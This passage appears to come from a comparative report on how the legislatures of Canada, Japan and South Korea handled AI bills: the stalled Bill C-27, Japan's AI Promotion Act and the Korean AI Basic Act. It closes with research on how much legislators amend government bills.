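The argument resumed on 17 October. Perkins said that witnesses could judge only legal text, because courts would interpret the act's words and companies could face heavy fines under it. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #89 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he compared the letter with the speech line by line. Champagne had told the committee that he would strengthen and clarify the commissioner's role, but in the letter the government only "would support" amendments to do so. Perkins accepted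 that the AI changes were harder to draft and suggested as a compromise that the minister produce the privacy texts at once and the AI texts when the AI hearings began. The Liberals tried to adjourn the debate but lost by six votes to five. Masse, who called the affair "a train wreck for no reason", backed the compromise.

Champagne had a fair case, because he had given more notice of his amendments than ministers usually do. If he had said nothing until the clause-by-clause stage, nobody would have complained about missing texts, but witnesses would have spent months criticising provisions he had already decided to change. Still, the delay was partly avoidable. He sent the privacy texts on 20 October, three days after the committee settled on the compromise, and warned in his covering letter that they had not been through full legal and linguistic review (Innovation, Science and Economic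 Development Canada, 2023). Drafts in that condition would have been just as useful to witnesses in September.

The text of the AI amendments followed on 28 November, nine weeks after the minister's promise. That day a witness told the committee that the act had no definition of a high-impact system, "even with the minister's letter" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). The witness was presumably relying on the October letter, and that part of the evidence was out of date within hours.

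The Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that only five hearings would follow the new AI texts. The official record lists ten more meetings on the bill between 30 November and 14 February. The committee apparently made more time than it had planned, though not all of it necessarily went to AI.

### What the new text changed

The November package, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), came with a guide explaining each change.

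| Subject | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact system | One that meets criteria in future regulations | One with an intended use in any of seven listed classes |
| General-purpose system | No separate category | One designed for, or adaptable to, many fields and purposes, with its own duties |
| Who has duties | Any "person responsible" for a system | Separate duties for those who supply models, supply systems or run them |
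| Investigations | The minister | The commissioner, who could enter premises, test systems and order audits |
| Orders to fix or withdraw a system | The minister | The minister |

The seven classes covered AI used in employment decisions, decisions about providing services to people, processing biometric data, ranking or moderating online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and police work. The company with the job-ranking software would now have known that the act applied to it. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that little of the old definition survived.

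The amendments also defined a machine learning model as a digital representation of patterns in data, which is broad enough to include the narrow tumour detector that Italy's definition left out. However, the health class excluded medical devices because Canada already regulated them under another law.

Before releasing a general-purpose system, a company would have had to assess the harm that could result from any reasonably foreseeable use, test its safeguards and write a plain-language description of the system's limits. It would also have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could identify text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. A qualified third party, paid by the company, would then have checked its compliance.

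Champagne put into the bill a list of high-impact classes that the government had meant to write later, whereas British ministers replaced detailed chatbot duties with a power to make regulations. Much of the Canadian bill still depended on regulations. Eight of the nine requirements a company had to meet before releasing a general-purpose system referred to rules the government had yet to make. Cabinet could also add, change or remove high-impact classes, after considering the severity of possible harm, the effects on human rights and whether another law already dealt with the risk. The government argued that AI would keep changing, and pointed to older Canadian laws on hazardous products that use schedules in the same way.

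Perkins objected most strongly to the class on online content. He told the committee that it would let the government moderate what Canadians see online. The text required companies that use AI to rank or remove posts to assess and reduce risk, but it did not directly let the government moderate content. The government's guide gave bias and psychological harm as the main concerns. But regulations would have settled the details of the companies' duties, so it was reasonable to ask how far a government could go with them. Perkins said that the department's most senior official had told business leaders that the aim was to tackle misinformation. The committee should have debated this, but it never reached clause 39, which contained the class.

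### Who wrote the amendments

The committee began examining the clauses on 8 April 2024. Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked whether the justice department or the industry department had written the list of high-impact classes. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, answered that the two had "collaborated to create the amendments", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. His answer covered all the government amendments, so members did not learn who had chosen the seven classes.

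Masse said that the bill was much smaller than the amendments meant to fix it. Perkins said there were 55 government amendments, and Schaan's reference to one labelled G-55 supports that figure. Champagne's letters of October and November had contained about 20 draft motions, so the government had probably added many more since, even if officials later split some of the originals. The hearings ended in February, so witnesses may never have commented on those additions.

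Masse also asked to see the drafting conventions that officials kept citing. Schaan replied that he was not a drafter and had no document to share (openparliament.ca). Parliament employs legislative counsel to write opposition members' amendments, but officials attend the committee's meetings and can criticize the drafting. During the study of the competition bill in June 2024, an industry official said that a New Democrat amendment would leave a redundant provision in place. Masse answered that legislative counsel had written the amendment and that it was consistent with the law. The committee rejected the amendment by six votes to four.

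The opposition's amendments could be technically sound. Champagne had proposed to recognise privacy as a fundamental right in the preamble to Bill C-27, but that preamble would not have appeared in the privacy act itself. The Conservatives proposed a preamble inside the act, as the Privacy Commissioner's office had recommended for the previous bill. According to openparliament.ca, Schaan told the committee that he saw no conflict between the Conservatives' preamble and the act's purpose clause, and that it was a more direct way to guide how courts would read the act.

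### Thirteen meetings on clause 2

At the start of the 116th meeting, members unanimously adopted a schedule that set aside April and May for the bill. Vis immediately moved to add four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Jean-Denis Garon, of the Bloc Québécois, asked what the point was of agreeing to a plan and contradicting it five minutes later (openparliament.ca). Vis's motion lost seven to four, with only the Conservatives in favour.

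The committee then took up the first government amendment, which added the number "1" to the title of the privacy act's schedule because the AI act would have its own schedule. Members discussed it for more than 40 minutes, which Jennifer O'Connell, a Liberal, called a filibuster. Perkins argued that the number was relevant because it implied a second schedule, the list of high-impact classes, and then attacked the class on online content. The chair, Joël Lightbound, told him that the committee would vote on that list at page 20 of its amendments package. The committee got no closer than this to considering the rewritten AI act.

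The record lists ten meetings on the bill in April and May. When the committee resumed work on it on 19 September, it was still on clause 2, debating a change that Perkins had proposed to the ninth amendment from his own party, the Conservatives. Michelle Rempel Garner, also a Conservative, moved for a study of a loan programme for young entrepreneurs. Garon said that "a circus of motions" would use up the committee's remaining months, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

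At the last meeting, on 26 September, the opposition first passed a motion, six votes to five, demanding documents about a federal technology fund. The committee then returned briefly to the ninth Conservative amendment, which would have given the Privacy Commissioner the powers that the bill gave to the new tribunal. Masse suggested waiting, because members had unanimously agreed to hear a revised government position on this. Perkins moved another motion, on subsidies for electric vehicles, and the chair let the officials leave, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

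The committee planned to return to the bill after a study of credit cards, but it did not. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament on the advice of the Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau. This ended the session, and C-27 lapsed before any committee or chamber had voted on an amendment to the AI act.

### Rewriting or delay

The opposition complained that the government wasted the committee's time by asking it to study a bill that ministers were still writing. This was true in the autumn of 2023, when the dispute over the missing texts disrupted three meetings and some witnesses prepared evidence on provisions that were about to change. The government introduced the bill too early, because it could not say which AI systems the act would cover.

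Yet disputes over privacy, not the rewriting, kept the committee from reaching the AI act. The AI texts had arrived more than four months before clause-by-clause study began. The privacy disputes were partly about the tribunal, which the government had kept from its previous bill and did not reconsider until 2024.

The Liberals blamed the Conservatives for the delay, and they had good grounds in the record. Garon agreed, although his party was also in opposition. The Conservatives had only four votes, but a member can use up a meeting without winning a vote. They had reason to want delay if they thought the AI act was beyond repair. In late 2023, during a House debate on splitting the bill, they called the act weak and outdated, and the Liberals accused them of obstruction (openparliament.ca (2023)). Some of the Conservative amendments were serious, and clause 2 was substantial because it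 contained 130 sections of privacy law.

Ministers placed a new and contested AI act behind a long privacy act, so any delay over privacy also held up AI. Conservative, Bloc and New Democrat members all argued at some point for separating the two. Separation would have helped the privacy act most. The AI act might still have failed, because it would have needed votes from parties that distrusted it, but MPs could at least have examined it while the texts and testimony were fresh.

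The government also caused some of the delay. The second reading debate began less than five months after the bill's introduction, not a year later as Perkins claimed, but it took up only six sitting days spread over nearly six months.

A strict timetable would have produced a decision on C-27. In February 2026 the House ordered its finance committee to finish a budget bill by 5pm on a set day, after which the chair would put every remaining amendment to the vote without debate (House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, *Evidence*, 2026). A similar order for C-27 would have needed another party's support, and MPs would have passed or rejected the AI amendments with little or no discussion, much as British MPs approved the chatbot power.

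### New bills in 2026

The government has since split AI regulation among several bills. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the campaign group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it a good first step but said its effect would depend on the details, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

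Five days later Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduced a new privacy bill, C-36. As introduced, it would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, which Champagne had needed amendments to do (CFJC Today, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). The bill includes rules on automated decisions but does not revive the AI act, according to the website AI Governance Tracker. Another bill would ban deepfakes in elections, and Solomon said the government had the tools it needed (The Logic, 2026).

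None of these bills would create a general law on high-impact AI. However, C-36 would set up the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and MPs can propose changes to its work that stay within the royal recommendation.

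## Japan and South Korea: a cabinet bill and a legislators' bill

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 26 December 2024, and Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed one on 28 May 2025. Officials wrote Japan's law, and neither chamber of the Diet changed it. In South Korea, legislators introduced 19 bills on the subject, and a committee merged them.

Unlike the parliamentary countries, South Korea has a presidential system, so the president does not need the Assembly's support to stay in office. The executive can still introduce bills, which a US president cannot do. Article 52 of the constitution gives that right to both the executive and members of the Assembly, so ministers could have proposed their own AI bill.

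### How the Japanese bill took shape

Japanese ministries draft cabinet bills, agree them with other ministries and submit them to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, whose lawyers check them against the constitution, existing laws and drafting conventions. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which coordinates policy across ministries, drafted the AI bill and was briefing the Bureau by November 2024. The outline in 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024) has almost the same parts as the finished Act: general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a headquarters to direct it. The outline uses circles as placeholders for the names of the plan and the headquarters, which officials had not yet chosen.

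The review extended to single phrases. In the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), dated 20 January, officials explained why the draft sometimes described measures "for" promoting AI and sometimes measures "concerning" its promotion. They said "concerning" also covers related work, such as improving the conditions for research, which the law should include. The reviewers also noticed that the draft asked the public to take an interest in the *promotion* of AI research, when it presumably meant AI itself, and officials revised the wording. Baroness Kidron's chatbot amendments, one of which required the opposite of what its supporters wanted, did not go through a comparable check.

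Experts also contributed to the bill. On 2 June 2025 the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, said the government had based it on an interim report that expert councils completed in February (内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025)). By the time the councils met for half an hour on 4 February (内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025)), the Bureau had been looking at the bill's structure for at least two months. Officials may well have drawn on the experts' earlier discussions, since one of the two councils was already holding its seventh meeting, but the public comments on the interim report came too late to influence the basic design.

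### Party review before introduction

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led most Japanese governments since 1955, examines cabinet bills before the cabinet approves them. A policy division of the party's legislators goes through the draft with ministry officials. The bill then goes to the party's Policy Research Council and its General Council. Once the General Council agrees, the party normally expects all its members to vote for the bill. The LDP's coalition partner at the time, Komeito, held its own review.

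A government backbencher who dislikes a clause therefore has most influence before the bill reaches the Diet. An LDP member can get the clause changed in a party meeting for which no official minutes are published, whereas a Conservative or Labour rebel in Britain would have to table an amendment, which leaves a public record even if it fails. The small number of amendments from government members is therefore poor evidence of how much those members changed the bill.

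On AI, the party's influence began even earlier. In its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the LDP's AI project team recalls that its first white paper, in April 2023, called for a new strategy and a central body to direct policy. The Act provides for both. The team's slogan in 2024 was to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, and the Prime Minister's Office's summary of the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, sets the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The team may not have written any of the bill, but ministers and the governing party clearly wanted the same kind of law.

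Party review could not guarantee that the bill would pass. The LDP and Komeito had lost their majority in the lower house, the House of Representatives, in October 2024, so they needed opposition votes there.

### Amendments in the Diet

Article 57 of the Diet Law sets the number of supporters a member needs before the full chamber will consider an amendment. The number is higher if the amendment would increase the budget or require new budget money:

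| | Ordinary amendment | Amendment that needs budget money |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives (465 seats) | 20 supporters | 50 supporters |
| House of Councillors (248 seats) | 10 supporters | 20 supporters |

The chamber or committee must also let the cabinet give its opinion on a costly amendment, but the cabinet cannot veto the debate. A committee member can move an amendment in committee without supporters. An amendment creating the hypothetical inspectorate with 50 staff would therefore be allowed in Japan if a large enough party backed it, whereas a backbencher in Britain, France or Ireland could not propose it without the government's help.

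The rule mainly disadvantages small parties. When the lower house's cabinet committee approved the AI bill on 18 April 2025, only the Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Communist member Tetsuya Shiokawa objected to the bill's description of AI as important for national security and called for a ban on its military use. Kiuchi replied that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. A ban would have required no spending, but the two parties had only 17 lower house seats between them after the 2024 election, too few to bring even an ordinary amendment before the full House without other members' support.

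The Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), the largest opposition party, had no such difficulty, because its 148 seats were almost three times the number needed to move an amendment that requires spending. Its annual report, *国会レポート2025* (立憲民主党, 2025), lists the outcome of each of the session's 59 cabinet bills. All but one passed, and the lower house amended 12 of them. The upper house, where the coalition still had a majority, amended none. The CDP moved 24 amendments to cabinet bills, and ten passed. One of the ten, to a bill on defence against cyberattacks, added a statement protecting the secrecy of communications and strengthened the Diet's role.

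The same Diet passed the AI bill under the same rules without changing it. The CDP thought the bill inadequate on risk because it did not state that AI should be human-centred and did not mention deepfake pornography, including sexual images of children. Adding a principle to the bill would have required no spending. Yet the party voted for the bill and, in its summary, mentions only supplementary resolutions as its way of dealing with the gaps.

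The Diet Law therefore does not explain why the bill passed without amendment. The CDP had enough seats to propose changes, and the government needed votes. The party may have used its bargaining power on pensions, teachers' pay and other bills that mattered more to its voters. The AI bill also imposed so few obligations that the party had little reason to fight over it.

### What the supplementary resolutions asked for

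A supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*) is a list of requests to the government that a committee adopts when it approves a bill. The minister usually replies that the government will respect it, but it has no legal force. According to the CDP's list, lower-house committees attached one to at least 53 of the 58 cabinet bills that passed. An opposition party can also accept a resolution when it fails to amend a bill. On a disaster relief bill in the same session, the opposition lost a vote on its joint amendment on welfare services, and the CDP then settled for a resolution and voted for the bill.

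The lower-house committee's resolution on AI has 15 points, in 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), and the upper-house committee's has 20, in 参議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). Several of these requests go beyond the Act:

| Subject | Request | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Follow the government's existing principles for a human-centred AI society | Both |
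| Deepfake pornography | Enforce existing laws strictly, press websites to remove images and consider further measures | Both |
| Companies that ignore official guidance | Consider effective measures against them | Both; the upper house adds overseas companies |
| New risks that existing law cannot handle | Consider regulation that becomes stricter as the risk rises | Both |
| Jobs | Study the effects of AI and support retraining | Upper house |
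| Data centres | Consider how to limit the effects on local residents, such as waste heat and lost sunlight | Upper house |

The request about companies concerns the main gap in the Act. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance and advice, but the Act sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Both committees recognised this but only asked ministers to consider what to do, with no deadline. Kidron got more in 2025, because the British law at least requires ministers to publish reports by a fixed date.

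In the resolutions, both committees also made requests on behalf of industry, asking ministers not to demand excessive information from companies during investigations and to build up Japanese-language AI models. The opposition parties that supported the resolutions were not trying to turn the Act into a regulatory law.

The committees made one request that was easy to meet, for a panel of experts to advise the new headquarters, with members who understood the ethical, legal and social problems of AI. The panel was at work by November 2025, according to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The government would probably have set up the panel without the request, because it already had an advisory council on AI.

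### Nineteen South Korean bills

In South Korea, ten members of the Assembly can introduce a bill, even one that would cost money. The law firm Shin & Kim counted 19 bills that led to the AI Basic Act: five from the ruling People Power Party, 12 from the opposition and two from members of both sides (*AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, 2024). The OECD's policy database gives the same total in its entry on the *AI Basic Act* (2026).

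The Assembly had been discussing such a law since its previous term, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. Bills in South Korea carry over between sessions but lapse when the Assembly's four-year term ends, as the earlier AI bills did in May 2024. Members started again, and by November the parties had agreed to pass a law before the end of the year.

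The science and technology committee combined parts of 19 bills into a new text, known as an alternative, rather than amending one of them. Korean committees can do this when several bills deal with the same subject. They then drop the original bills and record that the alternative reflects them. All the sponsors can claim a share of the credit, which helps explain why so many bills come forward. The practice also makes authorship hard to trace, since finding the source of a clause means comparing the alternative with all 19 bills.

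The alternative next went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks other committees' bills for wording and consistency with existing law. At its 17 December meeting, members objected to a clause on fact-finding investigations that the alternative had added, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. They also disagreed about the scope of the law and copyright in training data. The committee approved the bill the same day, and the full Assembly passed it nine days later with almost no votes against.

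The Ministry of Science and ICT had a large part in this even though it introduced no bill. Ministry officials attend Korean committee meetings and give the government's view of each clause. Before the Judiciary Committee, the ministry argued that later legislation could deal with the disagreements. British and Italian ministers made similar promises, and in all three countries members who accepted them lost the chance to settle the matter in the Act.

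The ministry also gained power over the details, because much of the Act depends on a presidential decree that the ministry drafts. The decree sets, for example, the amount of computing power above which developers of AI models must meet extra safety duties.

Calling the law a legislators' bill may also overstate the Assembly's independence from the executive. Korean ministries sometimes give a draft to a friendly legislator, because a member's bill avoids the regulatory review and public notice required for executive bills. Without knowing who drafted each of the five ruling-party bills, one cannot say how much of the ministry's wording was in the 19 bills.

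### The spending limit in South Korea

Under Article 57 of the South Korean constitution, the Assembly cannot increase any item in the budget, or add a new one, without the executive's consent. The article covers only the budget that the executive submits each year, not bills or amendments to bills. A bill that would require spending does, however, need an official estimate of the cost.

Members could therefore write bills with expensive provisions, and the Act has many. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed support for research, training data and AI data centres among the Act's main contents. A French deputy could not have proposed such grants.

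The limit matters later, when the Assembly considers the budget. If it created an AI inspectorate and the executive left the 50 posts out of the next budget, members could not add them. The opposition ran into this rule in December 2024, the month it helped pass the AI Basic Act. After talks with the government failed, its majority passed a 2025 budget on 10 December that cut 4.1 trillion won from the government's plans and did not increase any item.

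An executive that disagrees with the Assembly about AI oversight can therefore underfund that oversight, but only after members have debated and voted on it in public, and the executive has to defend the decision every year. A British government, by contrast, can prevent the vote on the oversight body itself by declining to move a money resolution.

The executive also has a veto. The president can return a bill within 15 days, and the Assembly then needs two-thirds of the members present to pass it again. The AI Basic Act had enough support to override a veto but did not face one. President Yoon Suk Yeol had been suspended from office since 14 December, when the Assembly impeached him over his declaration of martial law.

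### The two laws side by side

| | Japan: AI Promotion Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| First text | Cabinet Office officials | 19 members' bills, which a committee merged |
| Changes in parliament | None | No comparable count, because the committee wrote a new text |
| Duties on companies | Cooperate with government measures, with no penalty | Tell users about certain AI, label AI-generated content, and manage risks from high-impact systems and the largest models |
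| Public bodies | A headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister | A national committee, a policy centre and a safety institute |
| From introduction to passage | Three months | Less than seven months |
| In force | Fully from 1 September 2025 | From 22 January 2026 |
| Later changes | The Act itself requires a review | First amended in December 2025 |

The number of public bodies is less informative than it appears. South Korea's government had set up the national committee and safety institute in the autumn of 2024, and both were already working when the Act passed. The Assembly gave them a basis in law, which makes them harder for a later president to abolish. Japan's safety institute also already existed, and its director sat on one of the expert councils, but Japan's Act creates no new oversight institution outside the cabinet.

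The two laws impose different duties on companies, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A South Korean company that breaks the rules on notifying users, or disobeys an order to correct a violation, faces a fine of up to 30 million won (around $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. The ministry's power to investigate and order corrections probably matters more, and Japan's Act gives its government no equivalent power.

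The Korean text attracted more criticism. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a report for ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, describes it as the first law to combine AI strategy, industrial support and regulation. 김 and 오마르 admired the support for industry, but they thought the definition of AI was too broad and expected the computing threshold and labelling rules to produce paperwork instead of accountability. Combining 19 bills may have made the definition broader, since each party could keep what it cared about, although the EU's definition is also broad and came from a single proposal.

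The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, 23 days before it took effect. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the changes reorganised the national committee, added support for specialists, encouraged public bodies to use AI and required the government to listen to people who have difficulty using it. A draft decree of May 2026 would include job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region in this group. The amendments mostly add to the Act rather than fix the rules that Kim and Omaar criticised. They show that the Assembly can return to the subject quickly, which has some bearing on the law's long-term accuracy.

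### How far procedure explains the difference

Officials wrote Japan's weak AI law and legislators wrote South Korea's stronger one, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to conclude that control of the text explains the difference in strength.

Policy aims are the most obvious difference. Japan's governing party wanted a law to encourage AI, and the largest opposition party agreed with enough of it to vote in favour. In South Korea, members on both sides wanted industrial support and rules on trust in the same law. A bill does not impose light duties just because the cabinet wrote it. Canada's AI bill also came from ministers, but it would have let them order companies to stop using dangerous systems.

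Party control also differed, though neither government had a majority in the main elected chamber. In Japan, several parties shared the opposition's seats, and the government could win them over separately. In South Korea, the Democratic Party alone held more than half the Assembly's seats, so a government bill would have needed its agreement from the start, and ministers had little to gain from insisting on their own text.

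Comparisons within each country are more reliable because the rules stay the same. In Japan, the Diet amended 12 other cabinet bills in the session in which it left the AI bill unchanged. Cabinet drafting and the Diet Law's thresholds applied to all 13, so neither explains why only some were amended. The outcome most likely depended on how much the opposition cared about each bill and whether the coalition needed opposition votes.

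Members of the previous Korean Assembly had the same right to introduce bills, the same spending limit and the same power to merge texts. In February 2023 a subcommittee combined seven AI bills, but human rights groups objected to a principle of allowing products first and regulating them later, and the merged text went no further. Legislators passed a law in the next term under the same rules, when the two main parties agreed that they wanted one.

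## What research says about legislators' influence on bills

The AI cases are too few and too different from one another to show how often legislators change government bills. Political scientists have measured this over much larger sets of bills, but none of the main studies covers an AI law, and the fullest data on amendments stops in 2012.

### Amendments at Westminster

The most detailed work is on the British Parliament, which many scholars had dismissed as weak. Russell and Gover (2017) challenged that view in *Legislation at Westminster*. With two colleagues, they followed every amendment to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012, on subjects ranging from identity cards to welfare. Seven of the bills were from the Labour government and five from the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition. The team classified 4,361 amendments, checked each other's coding, and interviewed more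 than 120 people who had worked on the bills.

A simple count of amendments supports the view that legislators have little influence on bills. *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, reports that ministers proposed 886 amendments, of which Parliament accepted 839, or 95 per cent. Members outside the government proposed the other 3,475. Parliament accepted 125 of these but later reversed 99, leaving 26, or 0.7 per cent.

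These figures don't show what happens when a member withdraws an amendment and a minister returns with another version. The researchers therefore grouped amendments with a similar effect into "strands", each running from the first stage at which anyone raised the point to the last. A strand counted as successful if it included an amendment that Parliament accepted and kept, whoever had proposed it. Other strands were counted as contributing to a change, usually because a closely related strand succeeded. The 4,361 amendments formed 2,050 strands, of which members outside the government had started 1,864.

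| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-government amendments that Parliament accepted and kept | 26 of 3,475 (0.7%) |
| Non-government strands that led or contributed to a change | 294 of 1,864 (16%) |
| The same, without 70 strands that one concession on the Public Bodies Bill resolved | 224 of 1,794 (12%) |
| Share of all strands leading or contributing to a change that began outside the government | 294 of 476 (62%) |

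Ministers' own success rate also looks less impressive because about 69 per cent of their amendments had little policy substance, as they corrected wording or followed from other changes. Of the rest, 60 per cent responded to pressure from legislators. That is around 160 amendments, six times as many as the 26 that members got into law under their own names.

Shephard and Cairney found a similar result for a different chamber in *The Impact of the Scottish Parliament in Amending Executive Legislation*, which examined every amendment to the Scottish executive's bills from 1999 to 2003. Ministers seemed to dominate at first, but members had more influence once the researchers separated substantive amendments from minor ones and traced who first proposed each change.

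### Why members table amendments that fail

Many failed amendments were never meant to pass. Opposition front benches tabled 1,485 amendments at committee stage in the Westminster sample. Politicians told Russell and colleagues that they often wanted only to make a minister explain a clause. Others wanted to advertise a policy, embarrass the government, or arrange for a more important debate to start while colleagues were still in the building. Government backbenchers were often satisfied with a promise of guidance or money, or with a statement in Hansard about what the bill meant.

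The French copyright bill shows why the failure rate misleads. Deputies tabled more than a hundred amendments to a one-article bill that the Assembly then ran out of time to debate. In a simple count, every one would be a failure, although some of their sponsors wanted the bill to stall.

When members did want to change the law, they succeeded more often with cross-party support. In 2005–10, 20 per cent of non-government strands with cross-party support led or contributed to a change, compared with 7 per cent of those with support from a single party. Under the coalition the figures were 33 and 20 per cent. Popular ideas attract allies and would do better anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of recruiting allies. Still, Baroness Kidron's experience fits the pattern. She defeated the government on copyright with votes from several parties, and lost narrowly on chatbots when most Conservative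 peers did not vote.

Of the 139 opposition strands that contributed to a change, only 20 did so in the Commons without help from government backbenchers. Most of the rest involved the Lords, where the government has no majority. Financial privilege is therefore a more serious limit than it may sound, because it weakens the chamber where the opposition has the most success.

### What a better count would trace

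The strand method can also overstate legislators' influence, because it does not distinguish between large and small concessions. Kidron's copyright proposals would probably count as a success, since the government responded with amendments that are now law. But she wanted AI developers to disclose their training data, and got two reports and a progress statement. The method would give that the same weight as a real reversal in the sample, when ministers agreed to extend the corporate manslaughter law to deaths in custody.

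Counting strands can also understate influence. Canada's AI bill never passed, so every strand on it would count as a failure, although criticism had helped persuade the minister to rewrite most of the act. Influence before a bill is introduced is even harder to count. One government insider told the researchers that ministers had introduced the corporate manslaughter bill under constant pressure from their own MPs. Japan's party review also takes place at this stage.

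The Westminster data's most important gap on the money rules is that it has no separate category for amendments ruled out of order. It also cannot show how many proposals the rules barred, or how many members gave up after asking the clerks. A better count would start when a proposal is first made, perhaps in a committee hearing, and follow it through any barred, withdrawn or substitute versions to the final text. It would record who had to act at each step, by when, and whether anyone could enforce that duty. If the final text delegates power to ministers, the count would have to continue until they made the regulations.

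Official records make legislators' influence on bills slow to measure. England (2025), in *The assisted dying bill*, tried to establish whether the number of Lords amendments to that bill was a record, and found that the official statistics give only the totals tabled. *ParlLawSpeech* (Hetzer, Schwalbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a more useful source, a dataset with the full text of 43,582 bills, 28,124 laws and about three million speeches from eight European parliaments. Researchers can use it to measure how much a bill changed before becoming law, and may be able to tell from the speeches who asked for the change. They would still need the amendment papers to see which amendments a chair had barred.

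Counting amendments by author also misses cases in which a government amendment reduces Parliament's later influence. The Hansard Society's *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (2026) examines two late government amendments, including the one on chatbots, that let ministers reshape the Online Safety Act by regulation. The chatbot amendment moved the important decisions to a procedure in which members cannot change the text, but a strand count might still credit Kidron for it because she had pressed for action.

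### Who controls the agenda

Comparative researchers have mostly measured the rules themselves. In *Time as a Scarce Resource* (1995), Döring used a questionnaire answered by country specialists to grade 18 western European parliaments on how far the government controls their timetable. The seven grades run from Britain and Ireland, where the government alone decides the plenary agenda, to the Netherlands, where the chamber does. Döring also recorded which parliaments let ordinary members introduce bills that cost money.

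Wehner (2006), in *Assessing the Power of the Purse*, compared legislatures' power over the annual budget in 36 countries, using a 2003 survey. The index combines six features:

- the power to amend the budget
- what happens if the budget is late
- how freely ministers can move money afterwards
- the time for scrutiny
- the committees
- the legislature's own budget researchers

Each earns up to ten points, and Wehner rescaled the total to run from 0 to 100. The United States came top with 88.9.

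| Country | Who sets the agenda (Döring) | Members' spending bills (Döring) | Power to amend the budget, 0–10 (Wehner) | Overall budget power, 0–100 (Wehner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Government alone | Restricted | 0 | 16.7 |
| France | Government has priority and extra weight in the scheduling body | Restricted | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| United Kingdom | Government alone | Restricted | 3.3 | 22.2 |
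| Canada | Not covered | Not covered | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| Italy | Party leaders if unanimous, otherwise the chamber's president | Allowed with a source of funding | 10 | 33.3 |
| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | 3.3 | 45.8 |
| Japan | Not covered | Not covered | 0 | 52.8 |

The rankings are only a rough guide to what happened to the AI bills. Japan scores highest of the seven, but the Diet left the AI bill unchanged. Japan's zero for amending the budget is also odd, because the Diet Law allows amendments that increase the budget if enough members support them. Wehner warns that some of the survey answers were of questionable quality. Italy has the maximum score for amending the budget, but this did not help the senators whose amendments the Budget Committee opposed, because the index covers the annual budget and they were amending an ordinary bill.

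Some scores are also out of date. France gave its government less control of the timetable in 2008, and Italy's rules have changed too. In *Government Agenda Power in Parliamentary Democracies*, Zubek argues that a lack of data over time has held back this research, and proposes a new scheme for classifying the rules.

Döring found that governments that control the timetable also tend to control spending proposals, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across the 18 countries, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Governments in Britain, France and Ireland have both kinds of control. A British backbencher trying to add an AI inspectorate to a bill therefore faces both obstacles, and comparing countries won't easily show which one matters more.

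### What agenda control does to the result

George Tsebelis, a political scientist known for work on how many actors must agree before a law can change, explains that control over proposals is valuable because the proposer can choose the version it likes best among those that others would accept.

Suppose a country has no AI inspectors. A majority of members want 50 and prefer numbers closer to 50. The government wants 10. If members can amend the bill, they will change 10 to 50. If they can only accept or reject it, they will accept 10, because 10 is closer to 50 than zero is. If the government wants no inspectors, it can leave them out of the bill. Financial initiative puts members in much the same position, because they can usually cut the government's figure but not raise it.

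*The Role of Governments in Legislative Agenda Setting*, which Tsebelis edited with Bjørn Erik Rasch, compares 14 countries and broadly supports this. Governments with strong agenda powers, as in France and Britain, can get the outcomes they prefer. By contrast, the Dutch parliament significantly altered government projects, as did the Italian parliament in the early years of the study. The AI cases fit this pattern in Britain, but the French government had no settled text on copyright to defend and used its control of the calendar mainly to avoid a decision.

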